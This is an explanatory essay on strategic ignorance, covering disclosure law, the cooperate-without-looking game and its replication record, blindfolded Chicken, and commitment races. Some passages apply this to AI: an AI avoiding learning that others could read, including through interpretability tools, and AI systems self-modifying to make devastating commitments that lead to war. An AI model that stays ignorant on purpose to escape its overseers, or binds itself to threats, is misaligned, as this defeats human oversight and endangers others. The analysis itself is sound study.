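An agent that knows others will read whatever it learns can respond by learning less. Economists have studied this through laws that require sellers to disclose test results. Such a law lets others read what a seller knows, at least if the authorities can find out that the seller knows it.

Suppose an item is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0 to a buyer, buyers pay what they expect it to be worth, and a test costs the seller 1. If sellers must disclose the result, tested and untested items both sell for 5 on average, so no seller pays for a test.

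Sellers end up worse off when they may hide test results than when they must disclose them, which earns them an average of 5. If buyers expect no tests, a seller who tests can sell a good item for 10 and, by hiding the result, a bad one for 5. This averages 6.5 after paying for the test, so sellers have a reason to test. But once buyers expect every seller to test, they pay nothing for an item without a result. Sellers then have to test to get a good price for a good item, and they average only 4 after paying for the test.

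This fits with Shavell (1994). *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information. It distinguishes information that can raise an item's value from foreknowledge, which cannot, and finds it desirable to require sellers to disclose what they know. Buyers may need the right to stay silent, because a buyer who has to tell the landowner about an oil deposit before making an offer has little reason to look for oil, even if finding it would be useful to everyone.

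*The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) shows that even when testing is free, a seller's decision to test can depend on the disclosure rule. A seller who can hide bad results has every reason to run a free test. Buyers know this, so they take silence as a sign of bad results, which pushes sellers to disclose what they found. If disclosure is mandatory, buyers instead infer that a seller with nothing to report skipped the test. The duty to disclose therefore gives sellers a believable way to remain ignorant, and buyers can end up with less information than without it.

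A duty does not always stop firms from testing. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, let h be the harm a product can be expected to cause, and π(h) the firm's profit when consumers believe the harm is h. With a duty to disclose, finding out h is worth

E[π(h)] − π(E[h]),

where E stands for the expected value. This is positive, because the firm can adjust its price to the news and gains more from good news than it loses from bad news. If disclosure is voluntary, and consumers infer a harm of s from silence, finding out is worth

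E[max(π(h), π(s))] − π(s).

The second amount is larger for two reasons. A firm that tests can hide bad news, and a firm that does not test comes under suspicion, because s is higher than the average harm. Firms with low testing costs therefore test under either rule, and those with somewhat higher costs test only if they can stay silent. Polinsky and Shavell show that voluntary disclosure can be better for society, because the additional tests reveal more good news. Under strict liability, the choice of rule makes no difference, because firms compensate consumers for all harm and consumers therefore have no reason to respond to the risk.

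The balance also changes if sellers already suspect a defect. In *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) consider a homeowner who suspects water under the foundations and could hire a surveyor to check. Under a duty to disclose, owners with strong suspicions avoid the survey so that buyers will mistake their houses for better ones. Owners with little suspicion may commission surveys whose only use is to set their houses apart. Bar-Gill and Porat find that voluntary disclosure is then the better rule under some conditions.

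They also point out that a right to stay silent is worthless if a buyer may ask "Did you investigate and get bad news?" and the seller must answer truthfully. Tools that read a model's internal state could put an AI in the seller's position.

Stricter enforcement of a disclosure duty has a similar drawback. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, find that it reduces selective reporting but leads firms to search for less information. *Exposure to the unexpected*, a study of contracts, adds that a duty to disclose can lead people to withhold information they acquire after signing. If they cannot prove when they learned it, disclosing it may look like an admission that they broke the duty earlier.

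### When an agent should learn in the open

For an agent whose knowledge is always readable, learning something amounts to announcing it. Let V(b) be the payoff the agent expects when it and everyone else hold the beliefs b and act on them. If b₀ stands for their beliefs now, and bₑ for their beliefs after a result e, then looking is worth

Σₑ P(e) · V(bₑ) − V(b₀).

The value of looking can be negative despite Good's theorem, because V includes the responses of others. In the strong-or-weak game, V is 2 when the odds are even, 3 when everyone knows the defender is strong, and −10 when everyone knows it is weak. Looking therefore lowers the expected V from 2 to −3.5, a change of −5.5, so an AI whose knowledge others can read should not check the defender's strength.

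Being fully readable helps this AI, as long as it can choose not to check. If it doesn't check, the attacker can see that it knows nothing and launches a minor attack, which leaves the defender with a payoff of 2. An AI that could check in private and publish only the results it liked would always check, because proof of strength would help it whatever the attacker expected. The attacker would anticipate this and treat an unpublished result as a sign of weakness, and the defender's payoff would return to −3.5.

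An agent benefits from learning something that others can read when it gains more from good news than it loses from bad news, as Polinsky and Shavell's firms do. It also benefits when others will use the information in ways it likes. The simplest case is agents with identical goals. Bassan and colleagues give a more general condition, which is that a single outcome is best for everyone.

In zero-sum games, learning openly is safe, but it can stop being safe if the opponent can read what was learned. In the treasure game, a player who alone knows where the treasure is averages 3/4, but Mattsson and colleagues note that if both players know, each is back to 1/2. In another of their games, which has four equally likely states, shared knowledge can leave the defender worse off than if nobody had learned anything. In states A and B, only the defender's move matters, and the defender gets 1 if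 that move suits the state and 0 otherwise. In C and D, only the attacker's move matters, and the defender gets 0 if that move suits the state and 1 otherwise. The defender averages 1/2 when neither player has any information, but gets 0 if both learn that the state is C, or that it is D.

Revealing the state in all four cases leaves the defender's average at 1/2, because the gains in A and B cancel the losses in C and D. Revealing it only in A and B raises the average to 3/4. When the defender stays silent, the attacker can infer that the state is C or D but not which, and this doesn't help it choose a move. The defender has no incentive to say which, since that would only hurt it. A readable agent could get the same 3/4 by choosing a test that identifies A and B but cannot tell C from D.

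An agent can sometimes charge others for what they learn from it. In *Expected Value of Shared Information for Competing Agents*, Tomasik (2013) considers research that would be worth $1,000 to the agent who does it and $10,000 to a second agent, whose response would cost the first $3,000. The first agent would rather not do the research, but if the second pays it $6,000, each gains $4,000. Tomasik notes that such payments are hard to arrange in practice, and no payment could leave both better off if the second agent gained only $3,000 and its response cost the first $10,000.

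## Can an agent win trust by not looking?

An agent can win trust by not looking if its partner can see that it didn't look, and if the agent could have learned by looking when it would gain from letting the partner down. Staying ignorant stopped an opponent from taking precautions in the guessing game, and here it stops a partner from leaving. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, give the example of asking a colleague to proofread a paper. A colleague who agrees immediately makes a better impression than one who first asks how long it is, because the second may be willing to help only when it takes little effort.

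### The envelope game

Hoffman and colleagues model this as a game between two players, here called the agent and the partner. The game can last many rounds, each with four steps.

1. Chance decides whether the agent has a low or a high temptation to defect, which means letting the partner down for its own gain. A note of the result goes into a sealed envelope. The temptation is low with probability p.
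2. The agent opens the envelope or leaves it sealed. Opening it is free.
3. The agent cooperates or defects. It can make this choice depend on the temptation only if it opened the envelope.
4. The partner continues the relationship or ends it. If the partner continues, there is another round with probability w.

By the fourth step, the partner has seen whether the agent opened the envelope and whether it cooperated. The partner responds to those two choices, not to the note's contents, so this is a case of observed looking.

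If the agent cooperates, it gets a and the partner gets b. If it defects, it gets L when the temptation is low and H when the temptation is high, and the partner loses k either way. All of these numbers are positive, and H > L > a. Within a single round, the agent therefore gets more by defecting, even when the temptation is low, and it cooperates only for the sake of later rounds.

Hoffman and colleagues also assume that low temptation is more common than high (p > 1/2) and that

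pb − (1 − p)k < 0.

This assumption means that the partner loses, on average, by dealing with an agent that cooperates only when the temptation is low. Without it, the partner would have no reason to mind if the agent looked.

Suppose cooperation gives each player 1. If the agent defects, it gets 2 when the temptation is low and 10 when it is high, and its partner loses 4 either way. The temptation is low three times in four, and the chance of another round is 0.8, so a relationship that nobody ends lasts five rounds on average. If the agent cooperates only when the temptation is low, its partner loses an average of 0.25 per round (three-quarters of 1 minus a quarter of 4).

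The table gives the total payoffs for the policies that Hoffman and colleagues focus on, with the agent's payoff listed first. A partner who leaves if the agent looks also leaves if it defects.

| Agent's policy | Partner leaves if the agent looks | Partner leaves only if the agent defects | Partner always leaves after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate without looking | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 1, 1 |
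| Look, and cooperate anyway | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 1, 1 |
| Look, and cooperate only if the temptation is low | 3.25, −0.25 | 8.125, −0.625 | 3.25, −0.25 |
| Always defect | 4, −4 | 4, −4 | 4, −4 |

If the partner leaves when the agent looks, the agent's best policy is to cooperate without looking, which earns it 5. The partner also gets 5 and cannot do better, so this pair of policies is an equilibrium.

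### When trust depends on the sealed envelope

In general, cooperating without looking is an equilibrium if

a/(1 − w) ≥ pL + (1 − p)H.

The left side is what the agent expects to earn by cooperating for as long as the relationship lasts. The right side is what it expects to earn from a single defection, averaged over low and high temptations. The average matters because an agent that looks has already lost the relationship and has no reason left to cooperate. It therefore defects whether the temptation is low or high, and does no better than if it had defected without looking. In the example, the left side is 5 and the right side is 4.

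An agent can be trustworthy even when it looks, but this takes a stronger condition:

a/(1 − w) ≥ H.

If the partner does not mind the agent looking, the agent can wait for a high temptation and defect then. It will therefore keep cooperating only if the relationship is worth more to it than the highest temptation. In the example, the relationship is worth 5 and the highest temptation is 10, so an agent that is free to look can raise its payoff from 5 to 8.125 by defecting when the temptation is high, as the table shows.

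Trust depends on not looking when only the first condition holds, which happens when

pL + (1 − p)H ≤ a/(1 − w) < H.

In this range, cooperation is worth more to the agent than the average temptation but less than the highest one. If the high temptation in the example were 4, the partner could let the agent look, because the relationship would be worth more than that. If the high temptation were 20, the average would be 6.5, so the agent would defect even without looking.

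If the partner in the example expects the agent not to look, a secret look raises the agent's payoff by 3.125, while a look the partner sees lowers it by at least 1. But as in the guessing game, the agent would be worse off if nobody could ever see whether it looked. The partner would expect it to look and would leave after one round, so the agent would defect at once. The agent would get 4 instead of 5, and the partner would lose 4 instead of gaining 5.

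Not looking does not always win trust, even when the first condition holds. Whatever the payoffs, there is also an equilibrium in which the agent always defects and the partner always leaves. If the partner will leave anyway, the agent gets 1 by cooperating without looking and 4 by defecting.

Hoffman and colleagues argue that the partner does better by watching the envelope than by watching only for defection if there is even a small chance that the agent will look. Against an agent that never looks, the two approaches do equally well. In the example, a partner who meets an agent that looks and acts on what it finds loses 0.25 by leaving straight away, but 0.625 on average by waiting for the first defection.

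They also simulated populations in which successful policies spread, to see whether players who never worked out the game could end up behaving this way. Depending on the starting mix and the payoffs, the populations settled into widespread defection, cooperation without looking, or a mix of cooperation with and without looking. Cooperation without looking was stable only if enough partners left when an agent looked, about 64% with the payoffs in the example. If fewer left, an agent would gain by looking, despite the risk of losing its partner.

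Leaving the envelope sealed earns trust by removing a policy, as ignorance did in the guessing game. An agent that hasn't looked can't choose to cooperate only when cooperating requires little sacrifice. If the agent could visibly bind itself to cooperate whatever the note contained, it wouldn't need to leave the envelope sealed.

### A game played only once

In the repeated game, the agent cooperates because it wants the relationship to last. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) shows that not looking can win trust even if the players will never meet again. In the paper's game, the agent first chooses whether to open the envelope. The partner sees this choice and either leaves, in which case both get 0, or trusts the agent and stays. If the partner stays, the agent cooperates or defects, and the game ends.

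Unlike in the repeated game, the agent gets more by cooperating than by defecting when the temptation is low, so L is less than a, while H is still greater than a. An agent that hasn't looked may therefore cooperate even with no future rounds to protect, because cooperating is better on average.

Hilbe and colleagues solve the game backwards, starting from the agent's last choice. An agent that looked will cooperate if the temptation is low and defect if it is high. Knowing this, the partner stays with an agent that looked only if

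p ≥ k/(b + k),

where k is now what the partner loses if the agent defects under high temptation. An agent that did not look will cooperate only if a is at least as large as the average payoff from defecting, which is the same as

p ≥ (H − a)/(H − L).

The agent prefers to look if the partner will stay, so it looks when p meets the partner's condition for accepting this. If p is too low for that but still meets the second condition, the agent leaves the envelope sealed, the partner stays, and the agent cooperates. If p meets neither condition, the partner leaves.

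Suppose cooperation gives the agent 2 and the partner 1. When the temptation is low, defecting gives the agent 1 and the partner -1. When it is high, defecting gives the agent 4 and the partner -9. If the temptation is low at least nine times in ten, the partner accepts an agent that looks. If it is low at least two times in three, an agent that doesn't look cooperates.

| Chance of low temptation | What happens | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff |
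|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | The partner leaves | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | The agent does not look, the partner stays, and the agent cooperates | 2 | 1 |
| 95% | The agent looks, the partner stays, and the agent cooperates if the temptation is low | 2.1 | 0.5 |

In the middle row, the agent sometimes cooperates when it would have gained 2 more by defecting. Hilbe and colleagues point out that someone who saw only this last step might take it for altruism. Over the whole game, though, the agent does better by not looking, because its partner would have left if it had looked.

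This version gives a single prediction for each value of p, whereas the repeated game always has a second equilibrium in which the agent defects and the partner leaves. In this version, not looking is useful only if high temptations are neither too common nor too rare. If they are too common, an agent that hasn't looked will defect, and if they are rare enough, the partner will tolerate an agent that looks and accept an occasional loss. The same limits apply to the repeated game once a is replaced by a/(1 − w), the value of the whole relationship. With the payoffs used earlier, the chance of low temptation must be between 62.5% and 80%, and it is 75%.

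Hilbe and colleagues find that not looking is most likely to matter when the agent's greatest temptations coincide with the partner's greatest losses. If the partner in the example lost only 1 from a defection under high temptation, it would accept an agent that looked, as long as the temptation was low at least half the time. With a loss that small, the agent would never have to keep the envelope sealed to be trusted.

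The partner in this game knows whether the agent looked, but not what it found. A partner who could also read the note could stay when the temptation was low and leave when it was high. With a 50% chance of low temptation, the agent would then average 1 by looking and the partner would average 0.5, whereas both would otherwise get nothing. With an 80% chance, the agent would average 1.6 by looking, less than the 2 it gets by leaving the envelope sealed. Letting the partner read the note can therefore make trust possible when leaving the envelope sealed would not, but it does not always make looking worthwhile.

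### Do people trust those who don't check the cost?

People who cooperate tend to decide faster than people who defect. One explanation is that cooperating usually benefits them in daily life, so they save effort by not thinking about it each time. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that a quick decision also serves to show others that the person isn't weighing the downsides. This would only work if others can tell when someone is deliberating, and Hoffman and colleagues note that deliberation slows people's reactions, widens their pupils and raises their heart rate. If they are right, people should also put more trust in someone who cooperates without deliberating. They cite an experiment in which readers thought better of a person who returned a lost wallet without hesitation than of one who hesitated.

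*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) tested this with money at stake. Participants first had the chance to help someone at a cost to themselves. In one experiment, they could choose whether to find out the exact cost before deciding. In the other, the researchers measured how long they took to decide. Each participant then played a trust game with an observer. In this game, one player decides how much money to send to the other, the experimenter triples it, and the recipient decides how much to give back. The amount sent measures trust, and the share returned measures trustworthiness.

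Jordan and colleagues found that participants were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they made the decision. Those who did so won more trust than those who calculated first, and were also more trustworthy.

A larger replication of the study by Jordan and colleagues found no statistically significant effect in the original direction. That study was one of 26 online experiments from a leading journal that Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues repeated in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. They chose 24 because traders in a betting market thought them especially likely or unlikely to replicate, and drew the other two, including this one, at random. The replication had 1,826 participants, compared with 735 in the original, a sample size chosen to give a 90% chance of detecting an effect two-thirds as large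 as the first one. FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, also lists the replication as a failure.

This seriously weakens the study but does not refute all of it. Holzmeister and colleagues retested one central result from each paper and warn that the outcome may not apply to a paper's other results. Jordan and colleagues made separate claims about how people behave when observed, whom observers trust, and who deserves that trust.

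Engeler and Raihani (2024) tested each of these claims separately in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*. The paper is a registered report, which means the journal accepted the hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. They ran five experiments, each with at least 1,306 pairs of participants recruited online in the UK.

In the first experiment, participants saw a trust game between two fictional players. One sent 10 pence to the other, who ended up with 30 pence and returned nothing. A potential helper then received 10 pence and could pay to give the cheated player 15 pence. The helper knew only that this would cost between nothing and 10 pence, but could check the exact cost, which was always 5 pence. Afterwards, the helper played a trust game with an observer, who had 10 pence to send. All observers could take into account whether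 the helper had helped, and half could also take into account whether the helper had checked the cost.

Among potential helpers, 78% checked when observers could not see whether they did, compared with 69% when observers could. The difference is statistically clear, so people seem to avoid being seen checking, although most still checked when observers could see.

Not checking was also a sign of trustworthiness among people who went on to help. Helpers who had not checked returned 48.7% of the money they received in the trust game, while those who had checked returned 43.5%, a difference that was also statistically significant.

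The evidence that observers gave people credit for not checking is weaker. Observers sent 63.4% of their money to helpers who had not checked and 60.6% to helpers who had. The difference was not statistically significant on the test that Engeler and Raihani had chosen in advance as decisive (p = 0.13). A second planned analysis gave a Bayes factor of 6, meaning that the data fitted their hypothesis of a difference about six times better than the hypothesis of no difference, which they count as weak evidence. Among observers who answered at least seven of eight comprehension questions correctly, the gap was larger (68.3% to 62.7%) and just reached significance. Engeler and Raihani conclude that they replicated the earlier work, but describe the evidence on observers' trust as mixed.

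Even if the extra trust is real, it earned the helper very little. An additional 2.8% of 10 pence is less than a penny after tripling, and the helper kept only about half of that.

The envelope game suggests why observers might not care much whether a helper had checked. For each penny an observer sent, helpers who had not checked gave back about 1.46 pence on average, and helpers who had checked about 1.31. Sending money to either kind of helper was profitable, so an observer had no need to avoid the ones who checked. This resembles the one-shot game when high temptations are rare and the partner puts up with an agent that looks. Whether someone had helped at all mattered much more. People who refused to help returned only 21.3% if they had checked and 15.7% if they had not, so observers lost money on average by sending it to them. Observers sent them less than half as much as they sent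 to helpers.

The experiments also differ from the envelope game in how not looking could earn trust. In the game, an agent that hasn't looked cannot tell when it would gain by defecting, so the partner is safe even if the agent is selfish. In the experiments, the unchecked cost belonged to an earlier decision. When helpers decided how much money to return to the observer, they knew exactly what was at stake and could have kept it all, so not checking could only be a clue to their character. The clue was accurate because people who don't check what it costs to help also tend to return more money. The same may not be true of an AI, since a programmer could write a program that never checks a cost and never returns any money.

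### Why the signal did not carry over to punishment

Engeler and Raihani expected that people who punished a cheat without checking the price would also earn trust. In their second experiment, participants could pay to take 15 pence from the player who had returned nothing. The price was again between nothing and 10 pence, and participants could check it first. In the third, participants learned the price just before deciding, and Engeler and Raihani measured how long they took. In the other two experiments, participants knew the price and could check how much good their help would do or how much harm their punishment would do.

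The table compares people who did and did not check before they helped or punished.

| What they could check | Trust: sent to those who did not check | Trust: sent to those who checked | Returned by those who did not check | Returned by those who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own cost of helping | 63.4% | 60.6% | 48.7% | 43.5% |
| Own cost of punishing | 48.8% | 51.5% | 46.1% | 43.8% |
| Benefit to the person helped | 63.1% | 61.5% | 48.2% | 45.4% |
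| Harm to the person punished | 45.5% | 48.5% | 38.5% | 40.0% |

The gap between 48.7% and 43.5% is the only statistically significant one in the table. Observers sent slightly more to punishers who had checked the cost than to those who had not, the opposite of what Engeler and Raihani predicted. They also sent slightly more to slow punishers than to fast ones, though chance could explain both of these differences.

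Participants nevertheless behaved as if not checking would make them look better. The share who checked the cost of punishing fell from 67% when observers could not see whether they checked to 54% when observers could, a larger drop than for helping. Participants also decided about 8% faster when observers would learn how long they took.

One reason for the difference may be that someone who hesitates before helping is probably thinking about the cost to themselves, while someone who hesitates before punishing may also be reluctant to hurt another person, which is no reason to distrust them. Engeler and Raihani had tried to rule this out in the timed experiment by telling observers that the cost was the only new information the punisher had received.

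Engeler and Raihani also suggest that observers may be unsure whether to trust punishers at all. Almost everyone approves of helping the victim of a cheat, so the main doubt about a helper is whether the help was calculated. Punishment can look spiteful, and observers may feel that another participant has no right to punish, or that keeping the money was fair. Not checking the cost shows that a punisher was willing to pay a lot, but not that the motive was good. They considered whether punishing without checking might look incompetent, but thought this unlikely because helping without checking should then have looked incompetent too.

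The results for people who chose not to punish fit the idea that skipping a check is informative only when it suggests a motive. Punishing might have been free, so someone who declined without checking the cost was probably unwilling to do harm at any price. These people later returned 42.5% of the money they received, compared with 38.5% for those who checked the cost and then declined.

The last experiment shows a possible drawback of caring about how a check looks. Engeler and Raihani expected people to check the harm more often when observed, because it seems responsible to find out how badly a punishment will hurt someone. In the full sample, being observed made no clear difference. But among participants who understood the rules well, 75% checked the harm when observers could not see whether they did, and 64% checked when observers could. Observers did not reward punishers for not checking,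 and if anything sent more to those who had checked.

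## Why might an agent avoid learning what others have committed to?

An agent that would give way to a commitment can gain by visibly making sure it will not find out about one, because others then have less reason to commit. Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a threat cannot move someone who is unable to receive it. If someone never opens letters, a blackmailer who knows this will not bother to write. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, recall Schelling's two conditions for a commitment to be useful: it has to be irreversible, and news of it has to reach the rival reliably. An agent that visibly refuses to look prevents the second condition from being met.

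### Chicken with a blindfold

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The first driver's payoff comes first.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| First driver goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose only the first driver has time to commit, by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. If the first driver knows the second is watching, it throws out the wheel. The second driver then gets −10 if it drives straight and −1 if it swerves, so it swerves.

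Now suppose the second driver wears a blindfold and the first driver can see this. Throwing out the wheel no longer affects what the second driver does. If the first driver expects the second to go straight, it would lose 10 by throwing out the wheel, so it swerves and loses only 1. The blindfolded driver then gains 1.

The blindfold doesn't guarantee this result. If both drivers expect the first to go straight, the blindfolded driver swerves and gets −1. In another equilibrium, each driver swerves nine times in ten, both average −0.1, and they crash one time in a hundred. The blindfolded driver does at least as well in all of these equilibria as it does when the first driver knows it is watching. To be sure of winning, it would also have to visibly commit to going straight.

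The blindfold helps the second driver only if the first driver notices it before committing. If the first driver has already thrown out its steering wheel, the second driver is better off seeing this and swerving.

### Do people learn not to look?

In *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, Poulsen and Roos (2009) tested whether people recognise this advantage. Two players divided 100 points. The first demanded a number of points, and then the second did. If the demands added up to 100 or less, each player got what they had demanded. Otherwise, both got nothing. Before the first player made a demand, the second chose whether to see it.

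If both players care only about their own points, a second player who sees a demand of 99 will take the last point rather than get nothing. A first player who knows that the second will look can therefore demand almost everything. If the first player knows that the second won't look, each has to guess what the other will ask for. Any two demands that add up to 100 are an equilibrium, but an equal split is the obvious guess.

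In another version, the first player could not tell whether the second would look, so the second player had no reason to refuse.

In the experiment, 254 students at the University of Copenhagen played 15 rounds with randomly chosen partners. When first players could see whether second players looked, the share of second players who refused to look rose from under 40% at the start to over 85% towards the end. When first players could not see this, an average of 18% refused, and most looked from the start. The table gives the second player's average earnings in points.

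| | Second player did not look | Second player looked |
|---|---|---|
| First player could see this choice | 46.3 | 31.2 |
| First player could not see it | 21.4 | 33.7 |

Second players gained about 15 points by visibly refusing to look at the first player's demand. First players did about equally well either way, averaging 46.1 points when the second player visibly refused to look and 45.9 when the second player visibly chose to look. First players who knew that the second player would look demanded 63 points on average. Some second players then asked for more than was left, so both players got nothing. In a version in which the second player always saw the demand, 32% of second players did this when the demand was 70, and 70% did when it was 80. When the second player visibly refused to look, nine in ten first players asked for exactly 50, and the pair wasted fewer points.

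These rejections also explain why looking did less harm than it would among purely selfish players, where a second player who looked would get at most 1 point. Many participants needed several rounds to discover the advantage of not looking. Poulsen and Roos found that players were more likely to refuse to look if refusing had earned them a lot in earlier rounds. Past earnings did not fully explain the rise in refusals, and Poulsen and Roos attribute the rest to a better understanding of the game.

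### How ignorance can make a threat believable

Ignorance can also help the party that makes the threat. In *Arm's Length Relationships*, Crémer (1995) shows that if a principal, such as an employer, can learn about an agent's performance more easily, the principal may find it harder to commit to threats, and the agent may have less reason to make an effort.

In a simple example, a worker is equally likely to be able or not, and nobody knows which. A project succeeds only if the worker is able and works hard. Working hard lowers the worker's payoff by 3, and keeping the job raises it by 10. The employer threatens to replace the worker if the project fails.

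If the employer sees only whether the project succeeded, the worker has reason to believe the threat. The employer expects hard work, so it takes a failure as proof that the worker isn't able and prefers a replacement, who has an even chance of being able. By working hard, the worker keeps the job half the time, which is worth 5 on average. Subtracting 3 for the effort leaves 2, which is better than the 0 from slacking, since a worker who slacks always loses the job.

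Now suppose the employer can easily find out whether the worker is able. It will want to keep an able worker even after a failure, because the replacement might be worse. The worker therefore has an even chance of keeping the job with or without effort, and gets 5 by slacking but only 2 by working hard. The employer would do better if it could not find out and the worker knew this.

In Crémer's model, better information makes a promise not to renegotiate less believable. Crémer (2009), in *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard*, adds that cutting the flow of information between the two parties can also strengthen the agent's incentive to reveal what it knows.

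### Commitment races

In the Chicken example, only one driver had time to commit. If both can commit, each wants to do so before learning what the other has done. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that advanced AI systems could get caught in races of this kind.

The argument is about agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten another if it expects the other to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to a credible threat, unless doing so would damage its reputation enough to outweigh the benefit. Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards. Among them, an agent that commits early can control what later ones do.

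An agent gives way only to commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses, so "early" here does not refer to clock time. If an agent commits on Tuesday without knowing what another agent committed to on Monday, the Monday commitment can't influence it. Agents can also learn about commitments by reasoning about one another, so an agent in a race may have a motive to stop thinking as well as to stop looking.

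An agent also has good reasons to learn more before it commits. Kokotajlo accepts this, but argues that the pressure to be first will make agents commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. If two agents commit without knowing about each other's commitments, they can end up like two drivers in a game of Chicken who have both thrown out their steering wheels and can't avoid a crash.

Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each modify themselves to resist and punish bullying. One counts demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. That solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. When they meet years later, they end up at war.

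The two standards can easily conflict. Suppose two systems are dividing 100 units of a resource, and the first can use all of them but the second can use only 50. The Nash solution gives each system 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 67 and the second about 33, because each then gets two-thirds of its maximum. If the first system has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the second to the Nash solution, their demands total about 117 units, and each is a bully by the other's standard.

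One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could make a devastating commitment just by altering its code, and that others would find this commitment easier to believe than a person's. Some AI systems might also be harder to retaliate against, or care less about their reputation. Kokotajlo is not sure the problem is big, but thinks the stakes justify much more work on preventing it.

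Another objection is that a race can start only if information about the others' commitments has negative value for every party. An agent that could learn about a commitment without being harmed by it would have no reason to hurry. Suppose, for example, that the second driver in Chicken sees what the first has chosen before making its own choice. It has already bound itself, in a way the first driver can check, to swerve if the first swerves and to go straight with probability r if the first goes straight. By going straight, the first driver can then expect

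(1 − r) − 10r = 1 − 11r,

which is less than the 0 it gets by swerving if r is greater than one in eleven. The first driver therefore swerves, and the second gets 0 with its eyes open.

But the second driver must adopt this rule before the first commits, so it still has a reason to hurry. The rule also requires it to risk losing 10 when it could give way and lose 1, and an agent that cares only about future consequences would abandon the rule at that point. People disagree about whether updateless agents, which keep to the policy that looked best before they learned anything, would escape these races.

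The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could resist others' influence simply by not simulating them until it had committed. Its author then found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into a disaster.

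### When nobody needs to watch the leader

An agent may also not check what another agent has committed to because it is already sure what it would find. The commitment can then fail to influence the agent's choice, even if checking would take almost no effort.

*How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) gives an example in which two firms sell the same product and one, the leader, chooses how much to produce before the other, the follower. The leader's payoff is listed first.

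| | Follower produces the normal amount | Follower cuts back |
|---|---|---|
| Leader produces the normal amount | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| Leader produces a large amount | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

If the leader knows that the follower cannot see its choice, it produces the normal amount, because this gives it a higher payoff whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and does the same, so both get 6. If the leader knows that the follower can see its choice, it produces the large amount. The follower's best response is to cut back, so the leader gets 7 and the follower gets 2.

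Now suppose the follower can see the leader's choice only by paying a fee of 0.1. If the follower is certain that the leader will produce the large amount, it will cut back without paying. But a leader that knows the follower won't check can get 10 by producing the normal amount instead, so the follower would be wrong to be certain. In the only equilibrium where neither firm randomizes, both produce the normal amount and the follower doesn't pay. The fee therefore raises the follower's payoff from 2 to 6.

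In *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, Vardy (2004) reached this conclusion for any fee, however small. (A Stackelberg game has a leader and a follower, as in the example.) Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report Vardy's finding that the leader loses the whole benefit of commitment in every equilibrium where neither player randomises.

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, had already found a similar effect when looking is free but slightly unreliable. Suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's choice that is wrong one time in a hundred. If the follower is certain that the leader will produce the large amount, it will treat a report of the normal amount as a mistake and cut back anyway. The leader can then produce the normal amount and get 10, so once again there is no equilibrium without randomisation in which the leader produces the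 large amount.

In Bagwell's argument, an unreliable signal removes only the advantage that the first mover gets from being seen. If neither player randomises, the possible outcomes are the same as if both had chosen at the same time. In Chicken, one of these outcomes is that the first driver goes straight and the second swerves. The first driver could therefore still win with an unreliable signal, but could no longer force the second driver to swerve.

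### What happens if the leader is less predictable

Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out mixed strategies, in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) shows that his game always has a mixed-strategy equilibrium whose outcome is close to that of full commitment when errors are rare. In this equilibrium, the leader occasionally departs from its commitment, which gives the follower a reason to pay attention.

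The same idea works with the fee of 0.1. Suppose the leader produces the large amount 95% of the time and the normal amount otherwise, while the follower pays to look three-quarters of the time and otherwise cuts back without looking. Neither can gain by changing its policy. The leader averages 7, as much as if the follower could look for free, and the follower averages 2.1. If the report is instead free but wrong one time in a hundred, then in one equilibrium the leader produces the large amount about 99.5% of the time and averages 6.98.

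*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends the result for rare errors to games with more players. Rational players can still reach approximately at least one of the outcomes possible with perfect observation, unless the payoffs happen to take special values. A fee for looking can be more damaging than rare errors. Morgan and Vardy (2013) find that in many standard games, including the usual models of firms that compete on quantity or price, a small fee leaves the players with the same equilibrium payoffs as if the leader's choice were invisible.

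Even where an equilibrium close to full commitment exists, the players may not reach it. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, analysed several ways populations of players might gradually adopt better strategies. When reports were unreliable, only one process always led to the outcome with commitment. It required players to keep switching to the best response to everyone else's strategies, which Oechssler and Schlag consider somewhat unrealistic. All the other processes could lead to the outcome without commitment, and in typical cases they led only to that outcome.

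In the laboratory, people behaved more as van Damme and Hurkens would suggest. Huck and Müller had students play a leader–follower game with reports that were right 100%, 99% or 90% of the time. Each student played five rounds against different opponents. The table shows how many leaders chose the move that pays off only if the follower responds to it.

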